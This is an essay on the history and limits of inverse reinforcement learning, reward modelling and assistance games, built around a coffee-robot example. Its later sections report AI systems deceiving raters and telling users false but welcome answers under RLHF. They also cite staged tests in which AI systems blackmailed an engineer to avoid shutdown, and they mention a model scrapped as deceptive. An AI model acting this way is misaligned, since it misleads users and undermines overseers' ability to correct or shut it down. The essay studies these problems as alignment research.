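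These results show that IRL can be useful for training language models, but they are less persuasive as examples of value learning. In two of the three projects, a stronger language model (GPT-4 or GPT-5.1) wrote the demonstrations, so the inferred reward describes what that model tends to write, and only indirectly what any person wants.

### How broadly the 2025 survey defines IRL

The fullest statement of the continuity view is a survey by Sun and van der Schaar (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. They describe text generation as a reinforcement learning problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each action changes the state in a known way, by adding that token to the text. Only the reward is unspecified, so developers have to infer it from data. Sun and van der Schaar write that both RLHF and DPO "can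 be viewed as IRL methods" because both infer preferences or underlying objectives from human feedback.

They give several reasons for preferring a learned reward to imitation alone. One is the familiar point that people find judging easier than demonstrating. They also argue that a model that searches for high-reward solutions to maths problems may find ways of reasoning that its examples lack. A reward model can also filter answers after training, which a set of demonstrations cannot do.

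The survey defines IRL very broadly. It applies the term to Prompt-OIRL, which trains a reward model on records of which prompts led a language model to correct answers on maths problems. This method learns a reward from data but doesn't infer anyone's wishes. However, the survey's table of problem settings lists preference-based reinforcement learning separately from IRL, and puts RLHF and DPO in the preference-based category. Wulfmeier and colleagues also distinguish RLHF from IRL, writing that the two are related but that RLHF "differs in key aspects", since IRL learns from demonstrations and the agent's own behaviour instead of pairs of answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) also reserves the term for inferring rewards from demonstrations, though it lists recent uses of IRL on language models.

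### What the standard pipeline left out

In the assistance game, Ruth taught the robot by making one of each drink, although she slightly preferred tea. The Bradley-Terry formula, by contrast, assumes that a rater only reports which answer is better. In the standard setup, the rater doesn't choose which pair to see and can't use a preference between two answers to show that both are based on a misunderstanding of the question.

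A lot of data can partly make up for this. Ruth valued two teas at 1.02 and one of each drink at 1.00, so with β = 1 a rater with her tastes would prefer the two teas 50.5% of the time. If the formula is right, a thousand such comparisons would usually be enough to estimate θ to within about 0.06. The robot would then make 50 of each drink about nine times out of ten. Ruth got the same result with two cups, but a company can easily buy a thousand comparisons.

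RLHF also took less account of later consequences than IRL did. In the IRL version of the Boltzmann formula, the value of an action includes everything likely to follow from it. The standard language-model pipeline gives a whole answer one score, and the raters never see what happens next. If vinegar ruins a seal in Ruth's coffee machine a month later, the raters' comparisons won't reflect the damage.

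Within a single answer, though, the sequential side of IRL seems to matter less than one might expect. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that including a small model's own answers in the training data barely improved its score on maths problems, although its answers became more varied. They attributed the small gain to a language model's inability to take back a token it has written. They illustrated this with a toy problem in which an agent made an unintended move 10% of the time. Learning from its own attempts raised the agent's success rate by more than 11% when it could return from a wrong turn, but when it couldn't, the difference was much smaller and within the margin of error. By this reasoning, leaving out the sequential side should matter more for AI agents that can notice a mistake and go back.

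The behavioural model became simpler too. The standard formula uses the same β for every rater and every prompt, and treats mistakes as random, although raters tend to make systematic ones, such as favouring longer answers. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for some judgements that were pure noise. Jeon and colleagues' scheme permits a different β for each kind of feedback, and they warned that a robot with a wrong model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand. The 2025 survey describes several optional extensions to the basic recipe that try to improve the behavioural model, including reward models with variables for individual users.

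Reward modelling's largest omission is the probability distribution over reward functions. With the earlier payoffs, a robot that is 73% confident that Ruth prefers coffee should ask her, because asking is worth 9 and guessing is worth only 7.3. A robot that keeps only the best-fitting reward function concludes that she prefers coffee, values guessing at 10 and never asks. Reward models produce probabilities, but these are predictions of what raters will choose, not measures of uncertainty about which reward function is right.

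Jeon and colleagues attribute the omission to the full calculation being "often intractable", so many methods settle for a single best fit. Some researchers have since trained several reward models and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty, or learned distributions of reward scores. The survey presents using several reward models as a remedy for models that exploit errors in the reward model, and learning distributions as a way to handle differences between users.

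### Whether these parts were optional

A defender of the continuity view can reply that most of these parts were never essential to IRL. Ng and Russell's algorithms assumed a perfectly rational demonstrator who took no notice of the observer, and they returned one reward function. If IRL required teaching, a realistic behavioural model and a distribution over rewards, the first IRL algorithms would not qualify. Of the parts listed, only choices made over time were there from the start. Jeon and colleagues' history of the field supports this reply. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL of 2007 inferred a full distribution over rewards, but much of the later work, from Ziebart and colleagues in 2008 onwards, went back to fitting a single reward function. IRL researchers had therefore made this simplification before RLHF, and for the same practical reason.

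The reply works well for IRL as a technique, but shared mathematics cannot show that the research programme survived, because a shared programme also needs a shared aim. Economists and psychologists used the choice formula to model human decisions long before either method existed. Many chess rating systems use the same curve to predict who will win, which is not value learning.

Some researchers, including Christiano, worked on both value learning and reward modelling. Jeon and colleagues thank him and Shah, who has remarked on RLHF's Berkeley origins, for comments on their paper. But the two approaches had different aims. Ng and Russell wanted a reward function that would still apply after a person's circumstances changed, and ambitious value learners wanted one that a machine could pursue without that person's involvement. Chatbot developers mostly want better answers, with or without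 a separate reward function.

The claim that these parts were optional is hard to defend for assistance games and the wider programme of value learning. Dewey's 2011 learner was defined by the many possible sets of values it weighed, and the robot in the assistance game asked Ruth what she wanted only because it was unsure. Jeon and colleagues, who did most to describe comparisons and demonstrations with one formula, also hoped for agents that "maintain uncertainty over what their reward should be" and keep refining it using people's feedback.

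## The view that the older agendas were rightly set aside

Other researchers accept that the field dropped much of IRL and the assistance game, and think it was right to. Some give practical reasons, mainly that the methods did not suit the systems developers were learning to build. Others think the aim itself was mistaken, because people may have no reward function for a machine to recover.

### Why the formalisms were hard to use

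Lawrence Chan reached the practical verdict after working on assistance games himself. As an intern at Berkeley in 2017, he set out to remove the original game's odd assumption that the human knows her own reward function from the start. People often can't tell whether they like durian, for example, until they have eaten some. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* (2026) describes the version that Chan and his co-authors eventually published. It has a fixed set of actions, each with its own distribution of rewards. At each step the human suggests an action, the robot takes that action or a different one, and the human sees the result.

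Suppose Ruth has bought three unfamiliar kinds of coffee bean. If she asks for the second kind on Wednesday, she may have enjoyed it on Tuesday, or she may be curious because she has never tried it. The robot can't interpret the request without estimating what she has learned so far. It therefore needs a probability distribution over Ruth's probability distributions, whereas in the original game it needed one over θ. The solvers of the time, which tracked such beliefs explicitly, performed poorly with so many unknowns.

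Chan avoided this problem by simulating the whole game and training a neural network with memory to play the robot. The method worked, but the simulated human was one of five simple learning programs. When he submitted a more general version of the paper to a machine learning conference, the reviewers asked what the practical lessons were and rejected it. He and his co-authors then narrowed the paper to the simple setting above, which he now thinks removed most of what made the idea interesting. By his account, nobody in AI safety has really built on it.

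Chan concludes more broadly that such formalisms were "too hard to directly apply to large models and complicated settings in practice", and not very fruitful as theory either. He adds that "people have largely abandoned the study of reward learning formalisms for a reason". That abandonment alone is weak evidence against the formalisms, since researchers also leave good ideas when easier ones come along. His own project is better evidence, because he could not solve the version worth studying, only one too simple to teach much.

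Rohin Shah, who argued against ambitious value learning in 2018, thinks better of assistance games than Chan does. He has called them "math poetry about what we want", meaning that they describe good behaviour without explaining how to build a machine that behaves that way. One of his two reasons for not working on them is that they need explicit probability distributions over rewards with very many dimensions, and nobody has great techniques for that. The original assistance-game experiments used rewards with three and ten features. If a reward is a weighted sum of features and each weight can take ten values, a full table of the robot's beliefs has 1,000 entries for three features and 10 billion for ten. Approximations can shrink the table, but Shah expected general AI to arrive before good enough approximations did.

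His other reason is that developers don't design the reasoning of a deep learning system. Training searches through possible programs for one that performs well, and the intelligent part is the program it finds. For an assistance game to provide its safety benefits, that program would itself have to be uncertain about what people want and reduce that uncertainty by watching them. Developers can only constrain its behaviour on the training examples, and many different programs behave identically on those.

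Two programs could both ask Ruth "coffee or tea?" throughout training. One keeps a running estimate of her tastes and asks when the answer is worth the annoyance. The other has only learned that questions before nine o'clock score well. They would behave differently only in a new situation, such as when she is ill and wants neither.

Chan's network shows how the two reasons are related. It needed no explicit table of beliefs, which avoided the first problem but led to the second, since he couldn't read off whether it was tracking Ruth's beliefs or using a shortcut. He ran a conventional solver for hours to confirm that the network's policies were optimal in some of the small environments, but no such solver exists for a language model talking to the public.

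### The 2023 argument over relevance

An online essay in 2023 claimed that many people now saw Russell's assistance-game agenda as "mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", and cited the alignment researchers Shah and Alex Turner in support. Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, checked the citations and found that neither supported the claim. Shah's review even described a paper that used deep reinforcement learning on an assistance game.

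Shah agreed that the essay had misrepresented him. He divides alignment into two questions, what an AI system should do in theory and how to make it do that. Assistance games are an answer to the first and deep learning to the second, so developers can use deep learning to solve assistance games, and he had co-written a paper that did so. He also thought that chatbots had turned out to be "very assistance-flavored", which he counted as a successful prediction. But he doubted that the Berkeley work on assistance games had done much to cause this, so the research looked less useful to him in hindsight. He considered the second question more urgent, and he accepted "mildly against" as a description of his view on further work on assistance games for that reason.

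When Filan then asked him directly, Turner said he did think assistance games were mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence". He gave no reasons in that exchange, but he has argued elsewhere that it is a mistake to think of a reward function as specifying a trained system's goals. On his account, rewards during training strengthen or weaken whatever computations produced the behaviour, so training on a perfectly inferred reward function could still produce a network that pursues different goals. Filan disagreed and said people can do this kind of work with deep learning to the extent that they can do anything with it.

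Filan has the better case on whether networks can play assistance games at all, and AssistanceZero, a later system that learned to help in a much larger game than Chan's, supports him. Shah's worry remains, because a network that plays one assistance game well may not treat people's wishes as uncertain in other settings.

### Whether a learning rule only restates the problem

In 2022, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, made a more basic objection to the proposal in Russell's book *Human Compatible* that machines should start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour. Ngo argued that specifying a rule that ends up at a good goal is another form of the original problem of specifying a good goal. He called the uncertainty a "red herring" and said he would remove the assistance-game paper from the curriculum he had designed.

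The objection is easiest to see from what a designer has to supply. The learner needs a list of possible reward functions, a starting probability for each and a behavioural model. If that model is wrong, as it was about Ruth and the hob, more mornings of evidence only make the robot surer of its mistake. So the designer has to know a good deal about what people want, and about how they fail to get it, before the learning starts. (Critics also object that such a machine stops deferring once it has nothing left to learn, which is a separate argument.)

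But restating a problem can be progress if the new version is easier. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett, quotes an analogy from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for pessimism about alignment. Nobody can write down a rule that recognises cats in pictures, but people can specify a system that learns one. Another passage Barnett quotes suggests that a rule for finding human values could be much simpler than the values themselves, but adds that every formal proposal for such a rule up to 2017 had quickly failed. Ngo's objection therefore weakens the claim that assistance games solved the problem more than it weakens the case for working on them.

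Ngo thought pessimism about Russell's agenda was widespread in the field, and attributed it partly to Russell's unusual scepticism about deep learning. If so, some critics dismissed the agenda because they expected advanced AI to be built with deep learning, and that expectation has held up well.

### What language models already know about values

Barnett argued that language models had made much of the specification problem easier. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI had compared a misaligned AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room because it was told only to fill a cauldron. Barnett expected near-future AI systems to avoid this failure, because GPT-4 already tended to do what he meant instead of what he literally said.

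Barnett distinguished this from the weaker claim that an AI system understands human values internally, which would be little use if the system lied or stayed silent. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and he judged its answers to be nearly as reliable as an average person's. Value learning was trying to extract roughly this kind of function from behaviour. Ruth's robot, for instance, could ask a language model whether someone who leaves the hob on every morning wants it on, and the answer would be that she probably forgets.

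Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, replied below Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said the difficulty lies in getting values into the machine's preferences rather than its predictions, and that complicated values are harder to get in. Barnett had already granted that GPT-4's answers don't make any system care about them, but argued that MIRI had also described specifying the values as hard, and that this part now looked easier. Another critic said that a program could just as well telephone a stranger and ask what is good, which nobody would call progress on alignment. The reply was that a stranger would be slow and lack the context, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

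Vojta Kovarik took a position between these. He thought that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, but that it was an open question whether they still would under much stronger optimisation. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users cannot talk out of their safety training, without adding input or output filters. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allowed that GPT-4's decency could be fake, but found it more plausible that its training had generalised well. He added that this doesn't immediately show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

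Some later evidence favours the sceptics. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) cites 2025 work by Lynch and colleagues, which found that leading models pursued misaligned objectives far more often when they could act as agents than supervised evaluations had suggested. Those models could probably have predicted that people would object.

None of this helps the case for IRL. An inferred reward function is also only a description of what people want, and developers would still have to train a machine to pursue it. If motivating the machine is the hard part, IRL addressed the easier part, and language models have since brought a good deal of progress on that by other means. But they offer mostly ordinary judgement, which doesn't settle the harder questions in Christiano's ambitious version.

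### Whether there is a reward function to recover

These arguments all depend on the machine having something definite to learn. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that no reward function or other single scale can fully represent what people value. Their main reason is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. In their example, a person must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have no preference between the two and still not consider them equally good.

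A small change to the example shows why no reward function fits her. Suppose the second country now offers a slightly larger flat. She prefers the larger flat to the smaller one, but she still can't choose between the countries. Write u for the number that a reward function gives to each option. If she prefers neither original option, the function has to score them equally:

u(stay) = u(move).

The flat is an improvement, so

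u(move, larger flat) > u(move) = u(stay).

The function therefore implies that she now prefers to move, which is false. Changing the numbers can't fix this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2023 that found people do have such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation.

They also object to the way standard reinforcement learning adds up rewards step by step,

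U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T),

where each term depends only on the current state and action. Suppose Ruth has promised her sister the last bag of beans. The kitchen looks the same whether or not she made the promise, so the robot can't penalise breaking it unless someone has thought to include promises in the state. A utility function over whole histories can represent the promise, but it is so flexible that it can explain any behaviour at all, for example by giving a score of one to exactly what Ruth did and zero to everything else.

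Both objections rest on a claim by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people construct their preferences, often on the spot, from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or beauty. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can in that context, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing produces no ranking of the options.

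Spizzirri goes further, relying on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that there is no correct rate at which to trade values such as liberty and equality against each other. If Berlin was right, the "true utility function" that an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The robot in the game can be unsure which utility function Ruth has, but it cannot represent the possibility that she has none.

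That conclusion depends on Berlin's view, which is influential but disputed, and it doesn't rule out learning from behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option several scores, or a range, instead of a single number. They think a machine could in principle infer a person's standards by running the three stages of their model backwards, which would extend IRL. They doubt that decisions alone would provide enough information, and suggest combining such a model with what language models have learned about words like "helpful".

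Spizzirri objects that using several scores only postpones the problem, because the machine must eventually act, and then it needs a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a decision from the person. Spizzirri dismisses asking the person partly because it doesn't scale. That seems right for thousands of small decisions a day but wrong for a decision like whether to leave the country, which most people would want their assistant to ask them about.

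### Whether the same objection applies to preference fine-tuning

If people have no complete reward function, reward models have nothing complete to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say their criticism covers RLHF as well as DPO, which still assumes that a reward explains people's choices. The way the data is collected may even hide the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally make raters choose one of two answers and don't let them call the two incomparable. Forcing the choice can make a fully rational person look error-prone.

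Ruth's drinks show how this can happen. Suppose coffee beats tea by 2.7 points on taste, tea beats coffee by 1 point on health, and she has no settled view of how taste trades off against health. When someone makes her choose, she gives taste a weight w and health a weight 1 − w, with w equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 on a given morning. She picks coffee whenever

2.7w > 1 − w,

which means whenever w is above 0.27, or 73% of the time. Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 predicts the same 73% for someone who values coffee exactly one point above tea and makes mistakes. A reward model trained on her choices would therefore report a firm preference she doesn't have, and treat her teas as errors.

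RLHF learns one reward from many people, a difficulty that the robot in Ruth's kitchen did not have. Suppose one rater ranks coffee above tea above cocoa, a second ranks tea above cocoa above coffee, and a third ranks cocoa above coffee above tea. The raters then prefer coffee to tea, tea to cocoa, and cocoa to coffee, each by two votes to one. No set of rewards for the three drinks can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley-Terry model's best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although two thirds of the raters prefer coffee to tea.

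*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of at least one such cycle rapidly approaches one as the number of raters grows. A cycle somewhere among thousands of possible answers doesn't necessarily make any particular answer bad, but it means no single reward function can represent what the majority prefers. Written principles don't remove conflicts between values either. Spizzirri argues that telling a model to be helpful and harmless only states the conflict between the two, and that training then settles it with a weighting nobody can inspect.

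So the conceptual argument gives no reason to prefer reward models to IRL when both do the same job. Reward models fare better because developers have mostly used them for narrower tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Most rating tasks are of this kind, since raters judge how well an answer follows an instruction, not whether it makes someone's life go better. The objection is strongest against ambitious value learning, which aimed to learn one function for everything a person cares about. It could be as weak against narrow value learning, such as inferring that Ruth wants coffee by seven, as it is against a chatbot's reward model.

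Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align broader assistants with standards suited to their role, such as what makes a good assistant, rather than with preferences. The people affected would negotiate those standards. The field has been slow to adopt this approach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review that builds on their critique, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute. Relying on preferences matters less for a system that answers questions about descaling than for one that manages Ruth's money, messages and calendar for years, because over those years she will face choices where she has no ranking of the options for a reward model to learn.

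## The view that the open questions were left unanswered

Another group of researchers thinks the field moved on before solving the problems that value learning was meant to solve. They don't all want to return to the old methods. Stuart Russell wants machines that never treat their objective as settled, Joar Skalse wants proofs of when a learned reward can be trusted, and Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues want to replace RLHF with assistance games.

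### Russell on fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". A person specifies an objective, such as winning at chess or reaching the airport, and the machine works out how to achieve it. In an October 2026 interview described in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that this worked well in laboratories because the machines there could do so little. If a robot can only drive around a building, the person who tells it to go to the lift can foresee most of what might happen. For machines that act in the wider world, he used the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, so his food and family turned to gold too.

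Russell includes himself in the criticism. In *TI pioneer*, a November 2026 interview with Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, he said he had overlooked the problem when he and Peter Norvig wrote the first edition of their AI textbook in the 1990s. The book treated an intelligent agent as something that maximises a measure of performance, which covered route finding, games and robotics. He now thinks nobody can fit everything that matters into one such measure.

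In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell sums up the replacement he proposed in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. A machine built this way would treat both Midas's wish and his habit of eating breakfast as evidence about what he wants.

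Russell doesn't expect such a machine ever to finish learning. He said in the October interview that he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because people take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers impossible.

In the Estonian interview he argued that chatbots repeat the mistake. Reinforcement learning trains them to please the user, so they give the answers people hope for even when those are false. Under the penalised objective used in RLHF, this effect could be strong. Suppose Ruth says she has always descaled her coffee machine with vinegar, which damages its seals, and asks whether that is fine. Suppose also that raters who don't know about the seals prefer a reassuring answer to a warning 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. If the pretrained model was equally likely to give either answer and the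 penalty's β is only 0.1, training makes reassurance e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the warning.

Russell proposes a machine that is never completely certain of its goal and that, when it lacks information, puts the interests of humanity above those of the individual user. In Ruth's case, most of the protection would come from his first principle. Her approval would count only as evidence of what she wants, which is a working coffee machine, so the AI would gain nothing by falsely reassuring her. Serving humanity as a whole is harder, because people want different things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that Russell acknowledges this difficulty in his book, along with preferences that change, preferences for harming others, and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour.

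Developers can reply, as Shah has, that they gave up hand-written objectives when they adopted RLHF. Whether this answers Russell depends on what "fixed" means. Developers learn the reward model from people, but they then train the language model to score well on it, much as they would train a chess program to win. However, if Turner is right that training doesn't give a network the goal of earning its reward, "a machine pursuing a fixed objective" may describe the training process better than the finished chatbot.

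Some of Russell's recent criticism targets pretraining instead. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he told a conference in November 2026 that training on human writing produces "imitation humans", which are likely to acquire human objectives such as staying alive and gaining power. In Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he calls this way of training "intrinsically unsafe" and says that adding safety afterwards won't fix it. His evidence includes staged tests in which AI systems blackmailed an engineer who was about to switch them off. These tests don't establish that imitation caused the behaviour, since developers also train such systems with rewards. If he is right about pretraining, his own proposal has a problem too, because an assistance-game player built from a pretrained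 network could start with the same unwanted objectives.

The October interview followed OpenAI's decision to scrap its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model, which tests had shown to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said, as quoted in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The episode supports his view that current training leaves serious problems, but it isn't evidence that a machine uncertain of its objective would have done better, since nobody has built one of comparable ability.

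Russell also defends work that has gone out of fashion. In the mid-1980s there was a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, but some researchers kept working on neural networks. He told ERR that if they had stopped, there would be no large language models today. He complained that researchers have now found something that more or less works and are rushing ahead with that one idea. He was referring to neglect of the question of how to make programs that improve gradually with training, not to neglect of assistance games. The history is a good argument for keeping some people on unpopular ideas, but it doesn't show which ones. AI researchers of the 1980s also worried about how to get specialists to put their knowledge into rules, and language models were built without an answer to that question.

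### Skalse on trusting a learned reward

In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* (2025), Joar Skalse, who had nearly finished a doctorate at Oxford on the theory of reward learning, explains why he studies reinforcement learning now that language models exist. He argues that imitation is mostly limited to what people can already do. A chess program trained only on the games of strong players might become slightly better than any of them by combining their best moves. To invent new strategies and far surpass human players, it has to search for whatever wins, which requires a reward or something very like one. He expects the same to hold elsewhere once developers want AI systems to do more than automate familiar tasks, and he thinks they will then need to know whether the reward they have chosen is reliable.

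He says a theory of reward learning has to answer these questions:

1. What is the right way to express a goal to a machine? The default is a single discounted reward that depends only on the current state and action. Alternatives include several separate rewards, and temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "never" and "until".
2. How similar must two goals be before it is safe to maximise one in place of the other?
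3. How should researchers measure that similarity?
4. What happens when a machine pursues a goal that isn't similar enough, and do the results get worse gradually or suddenly?
5. Which learning methods would arrive at a good enough goal with unlimited data, how much data do they need in practice, and what errors would never go away?
6. How badly do these methods fail when their assumptions about people are wrong, for example about how people weigh the future against the present?
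7. If researchers know that a learned goal is off by no more than a certain amount, how should a machine pursue it safely?

The third question is less trivial than it sounds, because subtracting one set of rewards from another is a poor measure of how much two reward functions disagree. Suppose one function assigns 1 to Ruth's coffee and 0 to her tea, and another assigns them 1,000 and 0. The numbers are far apart, but both functions rank the drinks the same way. A function that assigns 0.001 to coffee and 0 to tea is numerically almost identical to one that assigns 0 to coffee and 0.001 to tea, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders.

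Skalse reported substantial progress on most of the list, including theorems of his own about IRL. He thought that with somewhat more attention, researchers could have a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" (specifying what people want an AI system to do) in perhaps one to three years, or between early 2026 and early 2028. The subject may not get that attention, since he also wrote that few people work on it. A finished theory might also show that reward learning can't solve the problem, and Skalse told a commenter that it should then explain why.

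He is similarly open-minded about IRL. It appeals to him mainly because its data is cheap. It can learn from things people already do, such as making coffee, while people have to be paid to compare two answers. But any behavioural model will be partly wrong, and if small errors in the model produce large errors in the inferred reward, he writes, "we should probably give up on IRL".

Skalse seems right that rewards matter, since developers now optimise them to improve on human examples. But many of the rewards in use are automatic checks, which did not have to be learned from people. His argument for a theory of learned rewards is strongest for tasks where a machine could outdo people and no program can check whether it has succeeded, such as planning a country's pensions for the next fifty years.

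Critics can also point out that the theory has yet to change any deployed system. Skalse concedes that the reward step is "not essential" for language models, because supervised fine-tuning or prompting can give similar results. A company that relies on those methods can reasonably leave his questions open. He wants the theory because testing shows only how a system behaved in the tests, whereas a proof with stated assumptions could establish limits on the behaviour even of systems more capable than people. But a proof about the reward would cover only part of that behaviour. Skalse says his agenda doesn't help with inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its developers specified, and that this may be the bigger problem.

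### The charges against RLHF in *AssistanceZero*

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Russell and Anca Dragan, criticises the training of current assistants more directly. Its most serious charge is that raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful answers, so RLHF rewards deception and manipulation when they work. In an assistance game, the score depends on what the person really wants, so the machine gains nothing by fooling her.

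They also argue that RLHF doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what a user wants, because it trains the model to produce single replies that raters like. This discourages clarifying questions and hedged answers. When the robot had no idea whether Ruth wanted coffee or tea, guessing was worth 5 on average and asking was worth 9. A rater who scores only the first reply would value the guess at 5 and the question at -1, because the benefit of asking comes later in the conversation.

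A related criticism of programs that autocomplete code is that they predict what the programmer would have typed, whereas a good assistant would complement the programmer's work. Similarly, if Ruth is grinding the beans, a helpful robot fills the kettle instead of grinding beans too.

Laidlaw and colleagues think researchers neglected assistance games because the games looked impossible to solve at any realistic size. The machine has to plan while uncertain which of an enormous number of possible rewards is correct, and it needs an accurate model of how people will respond. Chan met much the same obstacles and concluded that researchers had left for good reason. Laidlaw and colleagues responded by looking for a better algorithm, and trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft.

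Their experiments don't test these charges against RLHF, however. They compared their assistant with ones trained by imitation, and left out a full RLHF baseline because RLHF was hard to apply to the game. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether a step left was more helpful than a step up. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the paper's case against RLHF supported only by argument and other people's studies.

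A developer could also accept every criticism and still not want an assistance game. The problem with clarifying questions arises because raters judge one reply at a time, and they could judge whole conversations instead. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a similar proposal for language models. One model plays a user with a task that the assistant can't see. After the two exchange messages, another model that knows the task judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant then has a reason to ask questions and gains nothing by fooling the simulated user, though it could still gain by fooling the judge. If developers adopted this as one more way to run reinforcement learning, supporters of the continuity view could claim it as another case of absorption.

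### What the three views disagree about

The disagreement is partly about priorities, because someone who cares mainly about current chatbots can drop a question that someone worried about much more capable systems still needs to answer. But the three views also depend on factual claims that researchers can at least partly check.

- Could unlimited data about what people do or choose ever single out what they want? If not, reward models inherited this weakness from IRL along with its mathematics. Those who set IRL aside can reply that the ambiguity is harmless unless it changes what a system does.
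- How much does a slightly wrong behavioural model distort the learned reward? A small effect would support Skalse's hopes for IRL. A large one would justify abandoning it, but would also be a problem for RLHF, which has a behavioural model of its own.
- Are raters' mistakes the same problem as Ruth's hob, which she leaves on every morning without wanting to, or can developers remove them with better instructions and checks?
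- Would a machine that is uncertain about its objective really let people correct it? And do preference-trained models already ask, hedge and accept correction without any explicit uncertainty of that kind?
- Can anyone solve an assistance game at the scale of a language model? Laidlaw and colleagues think so, while Shah's worry is whether the network's uncertainty would carry over to new situations.

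## Whether behaviour can reveal what a person wants

Ng and Russell found in 2000 that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and they chose among them by preferring simple ones. Researchers have since worked out how much of this ambiguity would remain if a robot could watch a person forever. Most of their results assume that the robot knows how the house works, how steeply Ruth discounts the future and which behavioural model describes her, including the value of β. Even with this knowledge, it can't fully recover her rewards.

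### Potential shaping

Suppose Ruth's house has two rooms, A and B, and at each step she either stays where she is or moves to the other room. Staying gives her a reward of 1 in A and 2 in B, and moving gives her 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, staying in A for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, and staying in B for ever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20. If she starts in A, moving to B and staying there is worth 0.9 × 20, or 18, so she should move.

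In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way to change the rewards without changing the best behaviour. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. This is potential shaping. Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Staying in A still pays 1, but moving to B now pays 0 + 9 − 0 = 9, staying in B pays 2 + 9 − 10 = 1, and returning to A pays 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. These look like the rewards of someone who loves walking into B and is fairly indifferent to being there. Yet moving to B and settling there is worth 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, exactly as before, and staying in A is still worth 10.

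The additions cancel along any path, because the potential added when Ruth arrives in a state is subtracted at her next step. Over a whole plan, only −Φ of her starting state remains, which is the same for every plan open to her. The cancellation also holds if she is only Boltzmann-rational. Under either set of rewards, moving beats staying for one more step by 0.8 in A, and staying beats leaving by 3.8 in B, so she makes each choice with the same frequency under both.

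Ng and his co-authors wanted to give learning agents harmless hints, such as a small reward for getting closer to a goal. Their theorem is a problem for IRL because it means the robot can't tell from Ruth's behaviour which set of rewards is hers. Her behaviour supplies one probability for each of the two rooms, but the robot has four rewards to find. The two missing numbers are Φ(A) and Φ(B). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) makes the same count for any number of states and actions.

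Suppose the door jams while Ruth is in A. A robot that has stored the shaped rewards by state and action still assigns 9 to pushing the door and 1 to staying. Pushing for ever therefore seems to be worth 90, and staying 10. If Ruth followed the robot's advice, she would push for ever and earn a true reward of 0 instead of the 10 she would get by staying.

The advice is wrong because the robot attaches the bonus to the action. If it had stored rewards by where each step ends, a push that left Ruth in A would earn a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the advice would be right. But a robot that has only seen pushes that open the door has no data on what a failed push is worth to her.

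The ambiguity does no harm as long as the house stays the same. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips to infer how travellers on Google Maps choose routes, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Those routes use much the same roads that people had travelled on the recorded trips. But Ng and Russell wanted reward functions because they would still apply when Ruth moved house, and shaping makes them least reliable in that case.

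### What a second environment adds

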